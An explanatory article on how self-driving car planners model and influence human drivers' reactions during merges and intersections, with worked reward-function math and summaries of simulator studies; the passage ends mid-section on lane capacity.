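# How robots and self-driving cars steer people into behavior they can predict

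## The planning problem when people react to the robot

A robot that moves among people has to choose its actions while they choose theirs, and each choice depends on the other. Research on influence in human-robot interaction studies robots that exploit this dependence by taking some actions because of how a nearby person will respond. Many of the examples involve self-driving cars, usually during a merge.

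Suppose a self-driving car's lane ends in a few hundred meters and traffic in the next lane is dense. The car needs about 12 meters of free road, but the gap beside it is 8 meters long. The driver behind the gap may slow down and widen it, or move closer to the vehicle ahead. Whether the car can merge depends on what this driver does, which depends partly on what the car does. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (2021) uses a very similar situation as a simulated test. The gap is too small, but the driver yields if the robot car gradually angles its hood toward the lane.

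### Predicting first, planning second

Most existing systems plan in two steps, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals* (2025). One module forecasts where everyone else will be over the next few seconds, and a second then looks for a path that avoids those positions. Because the forecast comes first, it doesn't depend on what the car does next. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, objects that this treats people as mere moving obstacles.

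In the merge, the car predicts that the driver behind will keep pace and the gap will stay at 8 meters. The planner finds no safe path into the gap, so the car stays in its lane. Designers normally count on receding-horizon planning to correct early mistakes, but it doesn't help here. The planner works out a few seconds of driving, executes only the first step, then plans again from fresh sensor data. Since the driver has had no reason to open the gap, the new forecast matches the old one and the planner returns the same answer. If the next gap back is just as short, the car rolls to the end of its lane and stops. Roboticists call this the frozen (or freezing) robot problem.

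Uncertainty makes the planning problem harder. If the car's estimate of a neighbor's speed may be off by 1 meter per second either way, its prediction of the neighbor's position four seconds ahead may be off by 4 meters either way. On a crowded road, the zones that the planner must avoid then merge and leave the car no way through. Villaflor, Yang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tractable Joint Prediction and Planning over Discrete Behavior Modes for Urban Driving* that when uncertainty is high, the only perfectly safe action is to do nothing, which can result in deadlock.

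Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that better forecasts are not enough to solve this problem. Trautman's robot had to cross a busy university dining hall. Even if such a robot knows the exact path of every person, it freezes or swerves once people walk shoulder to shoulder, because their paths leave no opening, though the same people would have let it through. In one run, the robot took such a wide detour that it hit a wall. The planner did not represent how people make room for one another, and more precise forecasts of each person don't add that. The same problem arises in the merge. The forecast that the driver will hold an 8-meter gap may be entirely accurate as long as the car keeps to its lane. It is still the wrong basis for planning the merge, because the driver may react once the car starts to move over.

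Passengers and other road users have complained about Waymo's robotaxis hesitating at merges and getting stuck behind badly parked vehicles, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the company has since tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Greater assertiveness alone doesn't show that the software models how drivers react, because a car can become more assertive just by accepting tighter gaps.

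### Planning with the reaction included

To see what a model of the reaction adds, it helps to write down what the car is trying to achieve. Planners of this kind use a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes for an agent, which the agent then tries to maximize. Villaflor and colleagues add up four weighted terms:

- a collision scores −1 and ends the drive;
- the lane term is 1 at the center of the route and falls with sideways distance from it;
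- the speed term is 1 − |speed − limit| / limit, so a car at the speed limit scores 1 and a stationary car scores 0;
- driving through a red light costs points in proportion to speed.

A planner can keep choosing to stall because stalling, though bad for speed, is better than crashing.

Let *a* stand for the car's actions and *h* for the driver's. A predict-then-plan system forecasts *h*, holds it fixed, and looks for the *a* that maximizes *R*(*a*, *h*). To model the reaction, the planner only has to replace the fixed forecast with a function *g*, which gives the driver's likely response to each candidate plan, and maximize *R*(*a*, *g*(*a*)).

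Suppose a car gains 10 points for completing a merge, loses 1 for waiting another round, and loses 1,000 for a crash. It can also nudge by moving up to the lane line and watching for a second. It then merges if the driver yields, or steers back and loses 3 points. Under a fixed forecast, the driver has a 10 percent chance of opening the gap, whatever the car does. Driving straight in then scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1,000 = −899, and the nudge scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. Waiting scores −1, which is the best of the three. If the planner's model instead has the driver yielding 70 percent of the time once the car is at the line, the nudge scores 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1. The reward function and the available maneuvers are the same in both cases, so the second planner has a reason to nudge only because its model includes the driver's reaction to the car.

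The usual explanation for why a driver yields is that yielding is the driver's best response, the action that scores highest for one agent given what the other does. Drivers gain by keeping up their speed when the lane is clear, but once another car's front corner is over the line, keeping up speed risks a crash, and braking delays them by only a few seconds. Some evidence supports treating real merges this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes work by Kita, who modeled highway merging as a game and found that this explained human merging better than a fixed threshold for acceptable gaps.

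A planner can also rely too much on people reacting to the car. Systems that condition their forecasts on the car's own plan tend to drive more aggressively than those that don't, according to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026). The extreme case is a planner that optimizes both cars' paths together, as though it controlled the other driver too. Rhinehart, He and colleagues warn in *Contingencies from Observations* (2021) that such a planner can be so overconfident that it makes unrecoverable errors. For example, it may steer into a gap that the other driver never opens.

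Their remedy is a plan with branches. In their main example, a robot car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car whose driver may or may not yield. No fixed path is both quick and safe, so the best fixed plan is to wait outside the intersection. With a branching plan, the car can do better by entering the intersection, observing what the other driver does, and then turning or waiting. For this to work, the planner must model the driver as reacting to the car and also allow the car to react to the driver. The nudge in the merge works the same way, and it would be risky if the car could not steer back.

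### Modes and beliefs

The computation needed for branching plans grows quickly. A planner that can choose among eight kinds of behavior at each of ten time steps has 8¹⁰ possible sequences, more than a billion, for its own car alone. Villaflor and colleagues reduce this to eight by restricting each vehicle to one kind of behavior for the whole planning window.

Behind the shortcut is an assumption that most of this research shares: in a given task, people behave in one of a few recognizable ways, called modes. In the merge the modes that matter are yielding and not yielding. (Usage varies. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, call yielding an "intent" and keep "mode" for the finer difference between, say, gradual and sudden braking.)

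The car can't observe the driver's mode directly, so it keeps a belief, which is a set of probabilities over the possible modes that it updates with Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. For example, the car might start with a 0.5 probability that the driver will yield, then see the driver lift off the accelerator. If yielding drivers do this 60 percent of the time in that situation and other drivers do it 20 percent of the time, the probability of yielding rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. The car can predict the driver's behavior once this probability is near 0 or 1, but has to plan for both possibilities while it stays near 0.5.

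### What counts as influence

Every car on a road affects the others somehow, so "influence" needs a narrower definition. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) start with an initial robot policy (a rule that turns everything observed so far into an action) and a baseline human policy. They call a new robot policy influential if its expected total reward is higher than the initial one's and the person facing it follows a policy different from the baseline.

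The nudge that opens an 8-meter gap meets both conditions, because it changes a driver's behavior and the car gains from the change. If a sensor fault makes the car brake and the driver behind brakes too, the car gains nothing from that driver's reaction. Moving into a gap that was already wide enough doesn't meet both conditions either, since the car gains but nobody's behavior changes.

Sagheb and colleagues limit influence to settings where the robot's success depends on what the person does and the person is willing to adjust to the robot. A driver who is looking at a phone doesn't meet these conditions, even if the car nudges firmly.

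The formal definition compares outcomes before and after, so it doesn't strictly require that the person's change in behavior caused the robot's gain. That link is essential in ordinary usage, and influence here means a robot action that changes what a person does and is chosen because it serves the robot's objective. The formal definition also doesn't specify whether the person ends up better or worse off. A driver who loses one second and a driver who has to brake hard both count as influenced.

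### Three routes to predictability

Writers on the subject often praise "predictability" without saying who is supposed to predict whom. In the merge, there are three ways to achieve predictability.

The car can push the driver into one mode. If it moves over early and firmly enough, yielding becomes the best response for almost anyone, patient or not, and the car no longer needs to know which kind of driver it has met. Sometimes influencing people is the explicit objective. In driving tests by Sagheb and colleagues, the car's reward function subtracted the human driver's speed and penalized collisions, so the car was rewarded for slowing the person down. Other designers give the robot a bonus, called the stability reward, when its partner's strategy stays the same from one encounter to the next. Influence can also be a by-product. A car rewarded only for reaching the next lane will still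 nudge if its model predicts that nudging opens the gap. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes both cases. Its car merges in front of a person either to slow that person down or to reach its own goal sooner, and nobody programmed the maneuver by hand. A robot can therefore influence people even when its reward function has no term about them.

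The car can also find out which mode the driver is already in by edging toward the line and watching how the driver reacts. This is called probing, which means acting so that a person's reaction reveals their intention, style or attention. Probing mainly changes the car's belief about the driver. A driver who was never going to yield may still not yield, but the planner can now drop that gap and try the next one. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies the idea beyond traffic, with robots that steer people toward situations where their actions reveal more about their goal. On the road, a single nudge often both probes the driver and influences what they do. Chakravarty and colleagues include both effects in the planner's objective, with one term for learning about the other driver and another for steering the encounter toward preset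 cooperative behavior.

The third way works in the opposite direction, making the car's own intention easy for the driver to read. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly. The two properties can conflict. A driver who knows the car is changing lanes would expect a smooth, late merge, but a driver who doesn't know can recognize the merge from an early, slightly exaggerated drift toward the line.

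People and robots aren't necessarily predictable at the same time, and one's predictability can even undermine the other's. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* that some people take advantage of a robot once they learn that it always gives way. For example, drivers refuse to let a hesitant car in. These drivers are perfectly predictable, but the car is stuck at the end of its lane again. Some earlier controllers for repeated encounters instead kept people yielding by making the robot deliberately hard to predict, which reduced trust. So it matters which behavior a person settles into and what the robot did to cause it.

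### How the research developed

Trautman and Andreas Krause described the frozen robot problem in 2010. Trautman's fuller treatment and the work on legible motion followed in 2013. In 2016 Sadigh and colleagues brought influence into car planning by modeling the human driver as an agent who responds optimally to the robot's plan. Sagheb and colleagues classify this as a leader-follower game, in which one agent commits first and the other chooses its best response. Over the next few years other groups applied similar games to more kinds of traffic, and researchers on collaboration studied how the way a robot arm passes an object changes a person's grasp. By 2021 some robots were instead learning the partner's latent strategy from past interaction. A latent strategy is a compact description of how the partner is currently behaving, which the robot must infer because it can't observe it directly.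 Nearly all of these methods assumed that a person's way of reacting stays fixed. In 2025 Sagheb and colleagues introduced a framework that models people whose reactions change as they get used to the robot. In 2026 Mun and colleagues built a controller for repeated merges that weighs continued influence over the driver against the driver's trust in the car.

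## Planning through a predicted human reaction

A planner that maximizes *R*(*a*, *g*(*a*)) needs *g*, which gives the driver's likely response to each plan the car might follow. The merge example assumed a 70 percent chance that the driver would yield. The planner that Sadigh and colleagues built in 2016 predicts the response from a model of what drivers want. They first learn a driver's reward function from recorded driving. The planner then uses it to predict the driver's best response to any candidate plan, and searches for the plan whose predicted outcome scores highest for the car. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) explains the full method.

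### Learning a driver's reward function

Engineers can write down a reward function for their own car, but they have to infer the driver's. They do this with inverse reinforcement learning, which works backward from behavior: given recordings of what somebody did, it looks for a reward function under which doing that would make sense. Sadigh treats the driver's reward at each moment as a weighted sum of five features:

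- closeness to the edges of the road;
- distance from the middle of the lane;
- the squared difference between the driver's speed and the speed limit;
- how well the driver's heading lines up with the road;
- closeness to the robot car, on a scale that stretches along that car's direction of travel, so that being 5 meters behind it counts as riskier than being 5 meters to its side.

Sadigh chose the features by hand, and the recordings determine the weights. Since nobody drives perfectly, the method allows for drivers who sometimes pick a lower-scoring action. It makes the probability of a sequence of actions proportional to e raised to the power of its total reward. Suppose a driver can either brake or hold speed, and braking scores 2 and holding speed scores 1 under some set of weights. The model then gives braking a probability of e² / (e² + e¹), or about 0.73. If the driver in the recordings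 brakes almost every time, weights that widen the gap between the two scores fit better. The procedure adjusts the weights until the recorded driving is as probable as possible.

Real drivers choose from a continuous range of steering angles and accelerations, so there are infinitely many alternatives to compare. Sadigh therefore uses a version of the method in which each recording only has to be better than small variations on it.

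The recordings show how one person in a driving simulator reacted to robot cars that followed precomputed routes and did not respond to that person. The planner applies this one set of weights to every driver. Sadigh acknowledges that this is a strong approximation but defends it because even this simple model let the planner find maneuvers that affected people in the intended direction. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version that can also adjust the driver model during the encounter.

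### Why the driver became a follower

The car and the driver can each influence the other, and neither knows exactly what the other is trying to achieve, so it is natural to describe their interaction as a two-player game with incomplete information. Sadigh starts from that description but abandons it, partly because solving such games takes too long even when both players choose from a short list of moves. No known method solves them for continuous steering and acceleration.

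The game is also a poor model of people, who don't solve games in everyday tasks. It may have several solutions, called Nash equilibria, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a merge, the car goes and the driver yields in one equilibrium, while the driver goes and the car waits in another. The theory doesn't determine which one the car should plan for, and if each side acts on the equilibrium in which it goes first, they collide.

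Sadigh replaces this with a leader-follower game, in which the car commits to a plan for a short period and the driver chooses the best response to it. The derivation starts with a driver who predicts the car's next moves from what it has done so far and responds to that prediction. Sadigh then assumes that over such a short period the prediction will match the car's real plan. The modeled driver therefore foresees the car's next moves exactly and never tries to influence the car in return. Sadigh concedes that this model would fail against an adversary, but expects it to be good enough for day-to-day driving.

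Only the car now has a strategic decision to make, and Sadigh calls the result an underactuated system, the engineering term for a machine with fewer motors than ways of moving. In a crane, for example, a motor drives the trolley along the beam, but the load hangs from a cable, so the operator can steer it only by moving the trolley. Likewise, the robot car controls its own steering and acceleration directly, but it can control the human driver's only through the driver's reaction. The crane is much easier to plan for because a fixed formula describes how the load swings, whereas the car's planner has to solve an optimization problem each time it predicts what the driver will do.

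### The nested optimization

Let *a* stand for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few moments, and *h* for the driver's. R_R is the robot car's total reward over that period and R_H is the driver's. Both also depend on where the two cars are now, which the notation here leaves out. The inner problem is the driver's:

*g*(*a*) = the *h* that maximizes R_H(*a*, *h*)

The outer problem is the car's:

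best plan = the *a* that maximizes R_R(*a*, *g*(*a*))

The planner can't try every possible plan, so it starts with a candidate and improves it step by step. For this it needs the gradient, which shows how the car's reward changes with small changes to the plan. By the chain rule, the gradient has two parts:

dR_R/d*a* = ∂R_R/∂*a* + (∂R_R/∂*h*) · (d*g*/d*a*)

Changing the car's plan affects its reward in two ways. One is direct, such as the penalty for steering harder. The other is indirect, because the change alters what the human driver does, which also changes the car's reward. A planner that predicts the driver's actions first and then plans around them accounts only for the direct effect.

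The difficult piece is d*g*/d*a*, the rate at which the driver's response changes with the car's plan. There is no formula for *g* to differentiate, because each value of *g* is the answer to an optimization problem. Implicit differentiation gets around this. At the driver's best response, no small change in *h* can raise the driver's reward, so the slope there must be zero:

∂R_H/∂*h* = 0 at *h* = *g*(*a*)

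This is true whatever plan the car follows. If the plan changes a little, the driver's response must shift by just enough to keep the slope at zero. Differentiating both sides with respect to *a* gives

(∂²R_H/∂*h*²) · (d*g*/d*a*) + ∂²R_H/∂*h*∂*a* = 0

and therefore

d*g*/d*a* = −(∂²R_H/∂*h*²)⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂*h*∂*a*

The mixed derivative, ∂²R_H/∂*h*∂*a*, measures how strongly the car's plan shifts the driver's incentives. ∂²R_H/∂*h*² measures how quickly the driver's reward falls on either side of the best response. A driver whose reward drops sharply with a small change of speed will react only weakly to the car.

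A real plan contains a steering value and an acceleration for every time step, so these derivatives are matrices, and the first has to be invertible. The derivation also requires a smooth reward function and a driver whose choice is unconstrained, so it doesn't cover a driver who is already braking as hard as possible.

Sadigh passes the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard optimizer that estimates curvature from earlier steps to reduce the number of steps it needs. This brings the planner close to real time. The search is local, so it finds a plan that beats similar plans but can miss a better maneuver of a different kind. The car uses receding-horizon planning, which means it repeats the calculation at every time step. The survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) still describes solving these nested problems in real time as a computational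 challenge.

### A merge with two numbers

A small example shows what the second part of the gradient does. Let *r* be how far the robot car encroaches on the next lane, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and let *h* now be just the driver's speed in meters per second. Suppose the two rewards are

R_H = −(*h* − 30)² − 20*rh*

R_R = −(*h* − 25)² − 25*r*²

The driver prefers to travel at 30, but the penalty for speed grows the further the robot car has moved over. The robot car's objective favors the driver slowing to 25, which would open the gap, and penalizes the robot car for encroaching.

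The driver's best response is the *h* at which the slope of R_H is zero. Solving −2(*h* − 30) − 20*r* = 0 gives *g*(*r*) = 30 − 10*r*, which changes at a rate of −10. Implicit differentiation gives the same rate without solving for *g* first. The second derivative of R_H with respect to *h* is −2 and the mixed derivative is −20, so d*g*/d*r* = −(−2)⁻¹ · (−20) = −10.

Putting the response into the robot's reward gives

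R_R = −(5 − 10*r*)² − 25*r*² = −25 + 100*r* − 125*r*²

which is highest at *r* = 0.4. The driver slows to 26, and the robot's reward is −1 − 4 = −5.

A planner that expects the driver to stay at 30 whatever happens has a predicted reward of −25 − 25*r*², so it chooses *r* = 0 and gets −25. The gradient at *r* = 0 shows why the two planners choose differently. The direct part, −50*r*, is zero there, while the part that comes from the driver's reaction is −2(30 − 25) × (−10) = +100. Only the planner that includes the second part predicts a higher reward from moving over.

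If the driver doesn't react, encroaching by 0.4 gives the robot a reward of −25 − 4 = −29, which is worse than doing nothing. But encroaching matches doing nothing if the driver slows by only about 0.42 meters per second, roughly a tenth of the predicted 4. The example understates the risk of a real merge, because its R_R has no term for a crash.

The robot's move leaves the driver worse off, even though slowing down is the driver's best response to it. With the robot in its own lane, the driver travels at 30 and has a reward of 0. With the robot at 0.4, the driver's reward is −224 after slowing to 26 and would be −240 at 30. The planner does not count this loss because it uses the driver's reward function only to predict what the driver will do.

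### Maneuvers nobody programmed

To see what such a planner does in traffic, Sadigh first gave the robot car a baseline reward function much like the learned driver's, which favored speed and avoiding collisions. Sadigh then added a term for a particular effect on the person, left the planner to find the maneuver, and compared the resulting plans.

In the first scenario, the two cars began in separate lanes, and the added term penalized the square of the person's speed. The robot car moved in front of the person because its model predicted that the person would brake. In the second, the robot car began ahead of the person in the same lane, with a reward for getting the person to move left or, in another version, right. It straddled two lanes, which left the third lane as the person's easiest way past. The third scenario was a four-way stop where the person was supposed to go first, and the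 robot car reversed slightly. When ten people drove in a simulator with the robot car following these plans, their behavior shifted in the intended directions.

The car doesn't need such a term to merge ahead of someone. In an example by Sadigh and colleagues, it merges ahead because it predicts that the person will brake. When the planner treats the person as a moving obstacle, the car cautiously merges behind them.

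The researchers were surprised when the car backed up at the intersection, according to Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), which interviewed Anca Dragan, one of the planner's designers. The model had learned from highway driving that people often speed up when they have more space around them. At the four-way stop, the planner could create that space only by reversing. Dragan said that reversing makes a collision even less likely than staying still. The car wouldn't back up on a highway, and it shouldn't do so at an intersection if something is behind it.

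The planner has the car reverse because this reduces the modeled driver's collision penalty for moving forward. Nextgov presents the maneuver as a way for the car to signal its intentions, and a real driver who sees the car roll backward may well take it as an invitation. In the model, however, the driver already knows the car's plan, so any signaling is a side effect.

### Planning further ahead

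A short planning period makes it more plausible that a driver can foresee the car's plan, but it also limits what the car can attempt. Overtaking takes several seconds, and no driver can know a car's exact path that far ahead. Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) raise this objection to the 2016 planner in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, which Sadigh and Dragan also co-wrote. The paper argues that predict-then-plan systems err by having the car adapt completely to the driver's fixed path, and that the 2016 planner reverses this mistake by having the driver adapt completely to the car's.

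Their alternative has two levels. The upper level models a five-second game in ten half-second steps. At each step, the driver responds to the car's current action without seeing the rest of its plan. The car is still the leader within each step, but both the car and the driver can change their actions at the next one.

The upper level solves this game backward from the last step. For each possible situation and each action the car could take, it works out how likely the driver is to respond in various ways, with better responses exponentially more likely. It then averages the car's reward over those responses and records the best result. This produces a table showing how promising each situation is for the car. The lower level plans only half a second of steering and acceleration, with realistic vehicle physics, and looks for the plan that maximizes

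rewards over the next half second + table value of the situation at the end

In this way the car takes the longer interaction into account without planning it in detail.

Fully describing both cars takes eight numbers, which would make the table far too large. For a straight highway, Fisac and colleagues use three: the distance between the cars, the difference in their speeds, and the robot car's sideways position. That gives about 74,000 situations. A second version has about 227,000 because it adds the driver's sideways position, which lets the modeled driver change lanes too. The researchers computed both tables in advance, and a car would need more tables for other kinds of road. The computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles, so the planner handles one driver at a time.

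They tested it on a simulated two-lane highway with a simulated driver. The robot car's reward function included a target speed slightly above the driver's and a preference for being in front. In one merge, the robot car started behind the driver in the other lane. Using only the lower level, it passed the driver but never changed lanes. With either table added, it completed the merge.

The next test began with the robot car behind the driver in the same lane. Without a table, the robot car accelerated, then braked and stayed behind. With the smaller table, it changed lanes, reached almost 40 meters per second (about 5 above its target speed) and pulled back in ahead of the driver. With the larger table, it first drove up close behind the driver because, according to the table, a driver under pressure would gain by moving out of the way. It went around only if the driver stayed in the lane.

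Tailgating also emerged without anyone programming it. Fisac and colleagues point out that the car's aggressiveness depends on the reward function, to which a designer can add a penalty for making other drivers maneuver abruptly.

The table's benefit doesn't come only from letting the car look further ahead. The researchers tested this by extending the lower-level planner's horizon from half a second to two seconds and starting its search from several different steering paths. The planner could no longer run in real time, and it still failed to overtake. Against a driver who held a steady 24 meters per second, it braked abruptly and stayed behind, because at every step it predicted that the driver would accelerate hard to make room. The longer horizon didn't help because the planner still assumed that the driver knew its plan seconds in advance.

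Fisac and colleagues also depart from the 2016 method by leaving d*g*/d*a*, the term that captures how the driver's response changes with the plan, out of the lower level. Their planner improves the car's path while holding the driver's fixed, then recomputes the driver's response, and repeats. In the example with *r* and *h*, this ends at *r* = 0 and a reward of −25, because encroaching only lowers the robot's reward when *h* is held fixed. In the two-level planner, the incentive to influence the driver comes mainly from the table.

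When the researchers put the term back, the car became more aggressive in some situations. In the merge from behind, with either table, it tried to cut in before it had passed the driver and caused a collision. It showed the same aggression in the overtaking test with the smaller table. In other situations the term made no difference, and since it also takes a lot of computation, the researchers recommend leaving it out in these scenarios. These few simulated scenes show that the term can be dangerous when the planner expects a driver to make way in advance and the driver doesn't, but they can't show how often such crashes would happen.

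Whether the car overtakes also depends on its confidence in its driver model, which is set by a parameter called the inverse temperature. The higher it is, the more reliably the modeled driver picks the better options. The car overtook at a setting of 1 but stayed behind below 0.3, where the driver's more random choices made a collision more likely.

### Drivers who change their minds

In both planners the driver always moves second, but a real driver may approach an intersection intending to go first and then decide to wait. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (He, Dong and Li, 2025) includes this possibility in its driver model. It uses "leader" and "follower" to describe a person's intention rather than the order of moves. A follower intends to yield and chooses the action with the best worst case, given anything the other car might do. A leader intends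 to go first and plans on the assumption that the other car will act as a follower. Conflicts arise when both drivers are leaders.

The modeled driver keeps a belief about the robot car's role and updates it by comparing the car's movements with what a leader or a follower would have done. If the car looks more like a leader, a driver who also intended to lead may switch to following. The chance of switching at each update represents how easily the driver can be influenced.

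The robot car can therefore persuade the driver by moving like a leader early on. Its planner divides the next five seconds into two stages. The driver keeps one role throughout the first stage and may switch in the second, depending on what the car did in the first. The driver's initial role is uncertain, so there are two possible roles in each stage and four branches in total. The planner picks the path with the highest expected reward across these branches, while keeping the vehicles at least 7.5 meters apart with a probability of at least 98 percent.

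Here the driver has to work out the car's intention from its movement, so the car gains influence by making that intention easy to recognize. The 2016 planner uses a different mechanism, in which the driver already knows what the car will do.

He and colleagues simulated 1,000 approaches to an intersection for each set of conditions. Both vehicles started about 20 meters from the point where their paths crossed, at roughly 4 meters per second, and whichever reached the entrance first had the right of way. They also tested a robot car that used the same model of leader and follower roles as the driver but did not plan how to persuade. Against a driver who started as a leader, that car never went first, while a car with the persuasive planner went first in 87.8 percent of runs. This comparison somewhat overstates the planner's advantage, because the car without it started as a follower and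 was ready to yield. Persuasion did not help against a driver who started as a follower, since the robot car went first in 97.9 percent of runs without it and 96.4 percent with it.

The researchers then made the planner wrong about how easily the driver switches. These are the results for drivers who started as leaders:

| Driver's actual chance of switching | Chance the planner assumed | Car went first |
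|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 87.8% |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 86.3% |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 82.9% |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 78.1% |
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 78.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.0% |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.0% |

Overestimating the driver's willingness to switch did little harm, probably because a driver who kept going at one update could still switch at the next. Underestimating it even slightly made the car give way. He and colleagues attribute the sudden drop between 0.98 and 0.95 to the safety rule. If the planner assumes a 2 percent chance that the driver won't switch, an assertive approach can still meet the 98 percent requirement. At 5 percent it can't, so the car waits for a driver who would have yielded. The car can even lose its place to drivers who began as followers. When the planner assumed 0.70 for such drivers, the car went first in only 1.2 percent of runs.

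No run ended in a collision or broke the distance rule. But every simulated driver followed the same role-switching model that the planner used to predict them, and the planner's version was wrong only about the probability of switching. None of the simulated drivers misread or ignored the car's early movement.

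## Measured effects on drivers and on traffic

Real drivers may react less strongly than simulated drivers, or in different ways. Sadigh's dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives detailed results for the ten people who drove in a simulator alongside a car controlled by the 2016 planner.

### Ten people at the wheel

Eight men and two women, all licensed drivers with at least two years of experience, drove in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The robot car used its baseline reward function in the control condition. In the experimental condition, that function also included a term for what the person should do. Sadigh measured how closely each person's driving matched the intended behavior.

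| Scenario | What the added term rewarded | Result compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, cars in separate lanes | The person driving slowly | Lower squared speed: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Highway, robot car ahead in the same lane | The person moving left or, in another version, right | Sideways position shifted as intended: F(2, 227) = 55.58; p < 0.0001 for left, p < 0.001 for right |
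| Four-way stop | The person crossing first | More people crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

In the first scenario, people kept speeding up in the control condition but braked in the experimental one, so they didn't get as far along the lane during the test. At the four-way stop, the person usually crossed second in the control condition and first in the experimental one.

An F value compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over within them. Large values like these mean that the conditions clearly differ, but they don't give the difference in meters per second. By a standard conversion, the robot's reward function accounts for about 59 percent of the variation in squared speed and about 33 percent in sideways position, leaving aside steady differences between drivers. Both are large effects. But the study had only ten participants, so a number like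 160 in the brackets must come from measuring the same people repeatedly. The study is therefore strong evidence that these ten people reacted to the robot car, but much weaker evidence about drivers in general.

Sadigh also plotted a simulated driver who followed the planner's model exactly, the ideal case for the robot. The real drivers moved in the same direction but fell short of that ideal. Sadigh says this is because real people don't act exactly as the model predicts.

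A weaker reaction matters most when the car's plan depends on that reaction. Suppose the car at the end of its lane needs a gap to grow from 8 meters to 12. If the driver behind drops back at 2 meters per second, this takes two seconds. At 1 meter per second it takes four, and a car that began moving over based on the faster rate has to detect the difference and wait.

### Who gained in the simulator

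In the slowing scenario, the robot car gained only because its designers had written its reward function to reward slowing the human driver. The test didn't measure whether the car arrived sooner, and the person covered less distance. It shows that the car could influence a driver, but making someone brake does not in itself improve efficiency.

The lane-change scenario is harder to judge, since moving into an empty lane may barely inconvenience a driver. At the four-way stop, the person benefited by going first, and the robot car gave up its chance to do so.

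Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, summarizes the simulator study as showing that the robot earned significantly higher reward than a baseline that treats the person as an obstacle. In the dissertation's analysis, the conditions differ in the robot's reward function, and the outcome is the effect that the added term rewards, so higher reward does not mean faster driving. A car rewarded for slowing people down ought to do better on that measure than a car that isn't. To test whether modeling the driver's reaction helps the car with its own trip, researchers have to keep the car's goal the same and change only how it predicts the driver.

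### Finishing the car's own maneuver sooner

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* reports that a car is more efficient when it plans with the driver's reaction in mind than when it treats the driver as a moving obstacle. The paper also reports that probing the driver is more efficient than waiting for evidence.

In a simulation in *Interaction and Decision Making-aware Motion Planning using Branch Model Predictive Control* (2023), a self-driving car saves time when its planner predicts that another driver will adapt to it. The car is standing at a junction while another vehicle approaches on the main road, faster than the self-driving car's target speed. If the planner predicts that the vehicle will hold its speed, the car waits and pulls out behind it. If the planner predicts that the driver will adapt, the car pulls out ahead. With a single approaching vehicle, waiting adds a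 few seconds. In packed traffic, the car that waits could be stuck at the junction indefinitely, which is another instance of the frozen robot problem.

The planner also caps how hard it assumes the other driver can brake, so it won't pull out if that would force the driver to make an emergency stop. This example compares the two models' plans at one moment, so it shows why the decision changes but not how much time a car would save over many real merges.

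A maneuver that saves the car time may delay other drivers. He and colleagues counted a test as a success if the car went first, regardless of how long the other driver was delayed. Suppose a merge saves the car ten seconds and delays the driver behind it by two. Together they save eight seconds. But if five more drivers further back also lose two seconds each, the total delay is twelve seconds, which is more than the car saved.

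Researchers worried early on that self-driving cars might get ahead by inconveniencing other drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) observes that cars using game theory to plan had started to cut people off and to inch forward at intersections to go first.

Drivers sometimes benefit in ways no one planned. In one of Sadigh's simulations, the robot car slowed down and shifted away from a driver to find out whether that driver wanted to merge into its lane. This made room, so the driver finished merging sooner, even though the robot car's reward function didn't reward helping.

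### Fitting more cars on the road

Making drivers change lanes may be useful when there are many cars on the road, though it has no obvious value when there are only two. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) uses the 2016 planner to rearrange traffic. Its robot cars get human drivers to leave some lanes so that autonomous cars can travel there together.

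The benefit comes from platooning. Autonomous cars that communicate can follow one another closely, but an autonomous car behind a human driver needs the ordinary gap, and so does a human driver behind anyone. Let *L* be the length of a car, *h* the ordinary gap, *s* the short gap between two autonomous cars, and α the share of cars that are autonomous. If the cars are in random order, a given car gets the short gap only when it and the car ahead are both autonomous, which has probability α². The average length of road per car is then

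*L* + α²*s* + (1 − α²)*h*

If all the autonomous cars in a lane form one long platoon, practically every one of them gets the short gap, and the average becomes

*L* + α*s* + (1 − α)*h*

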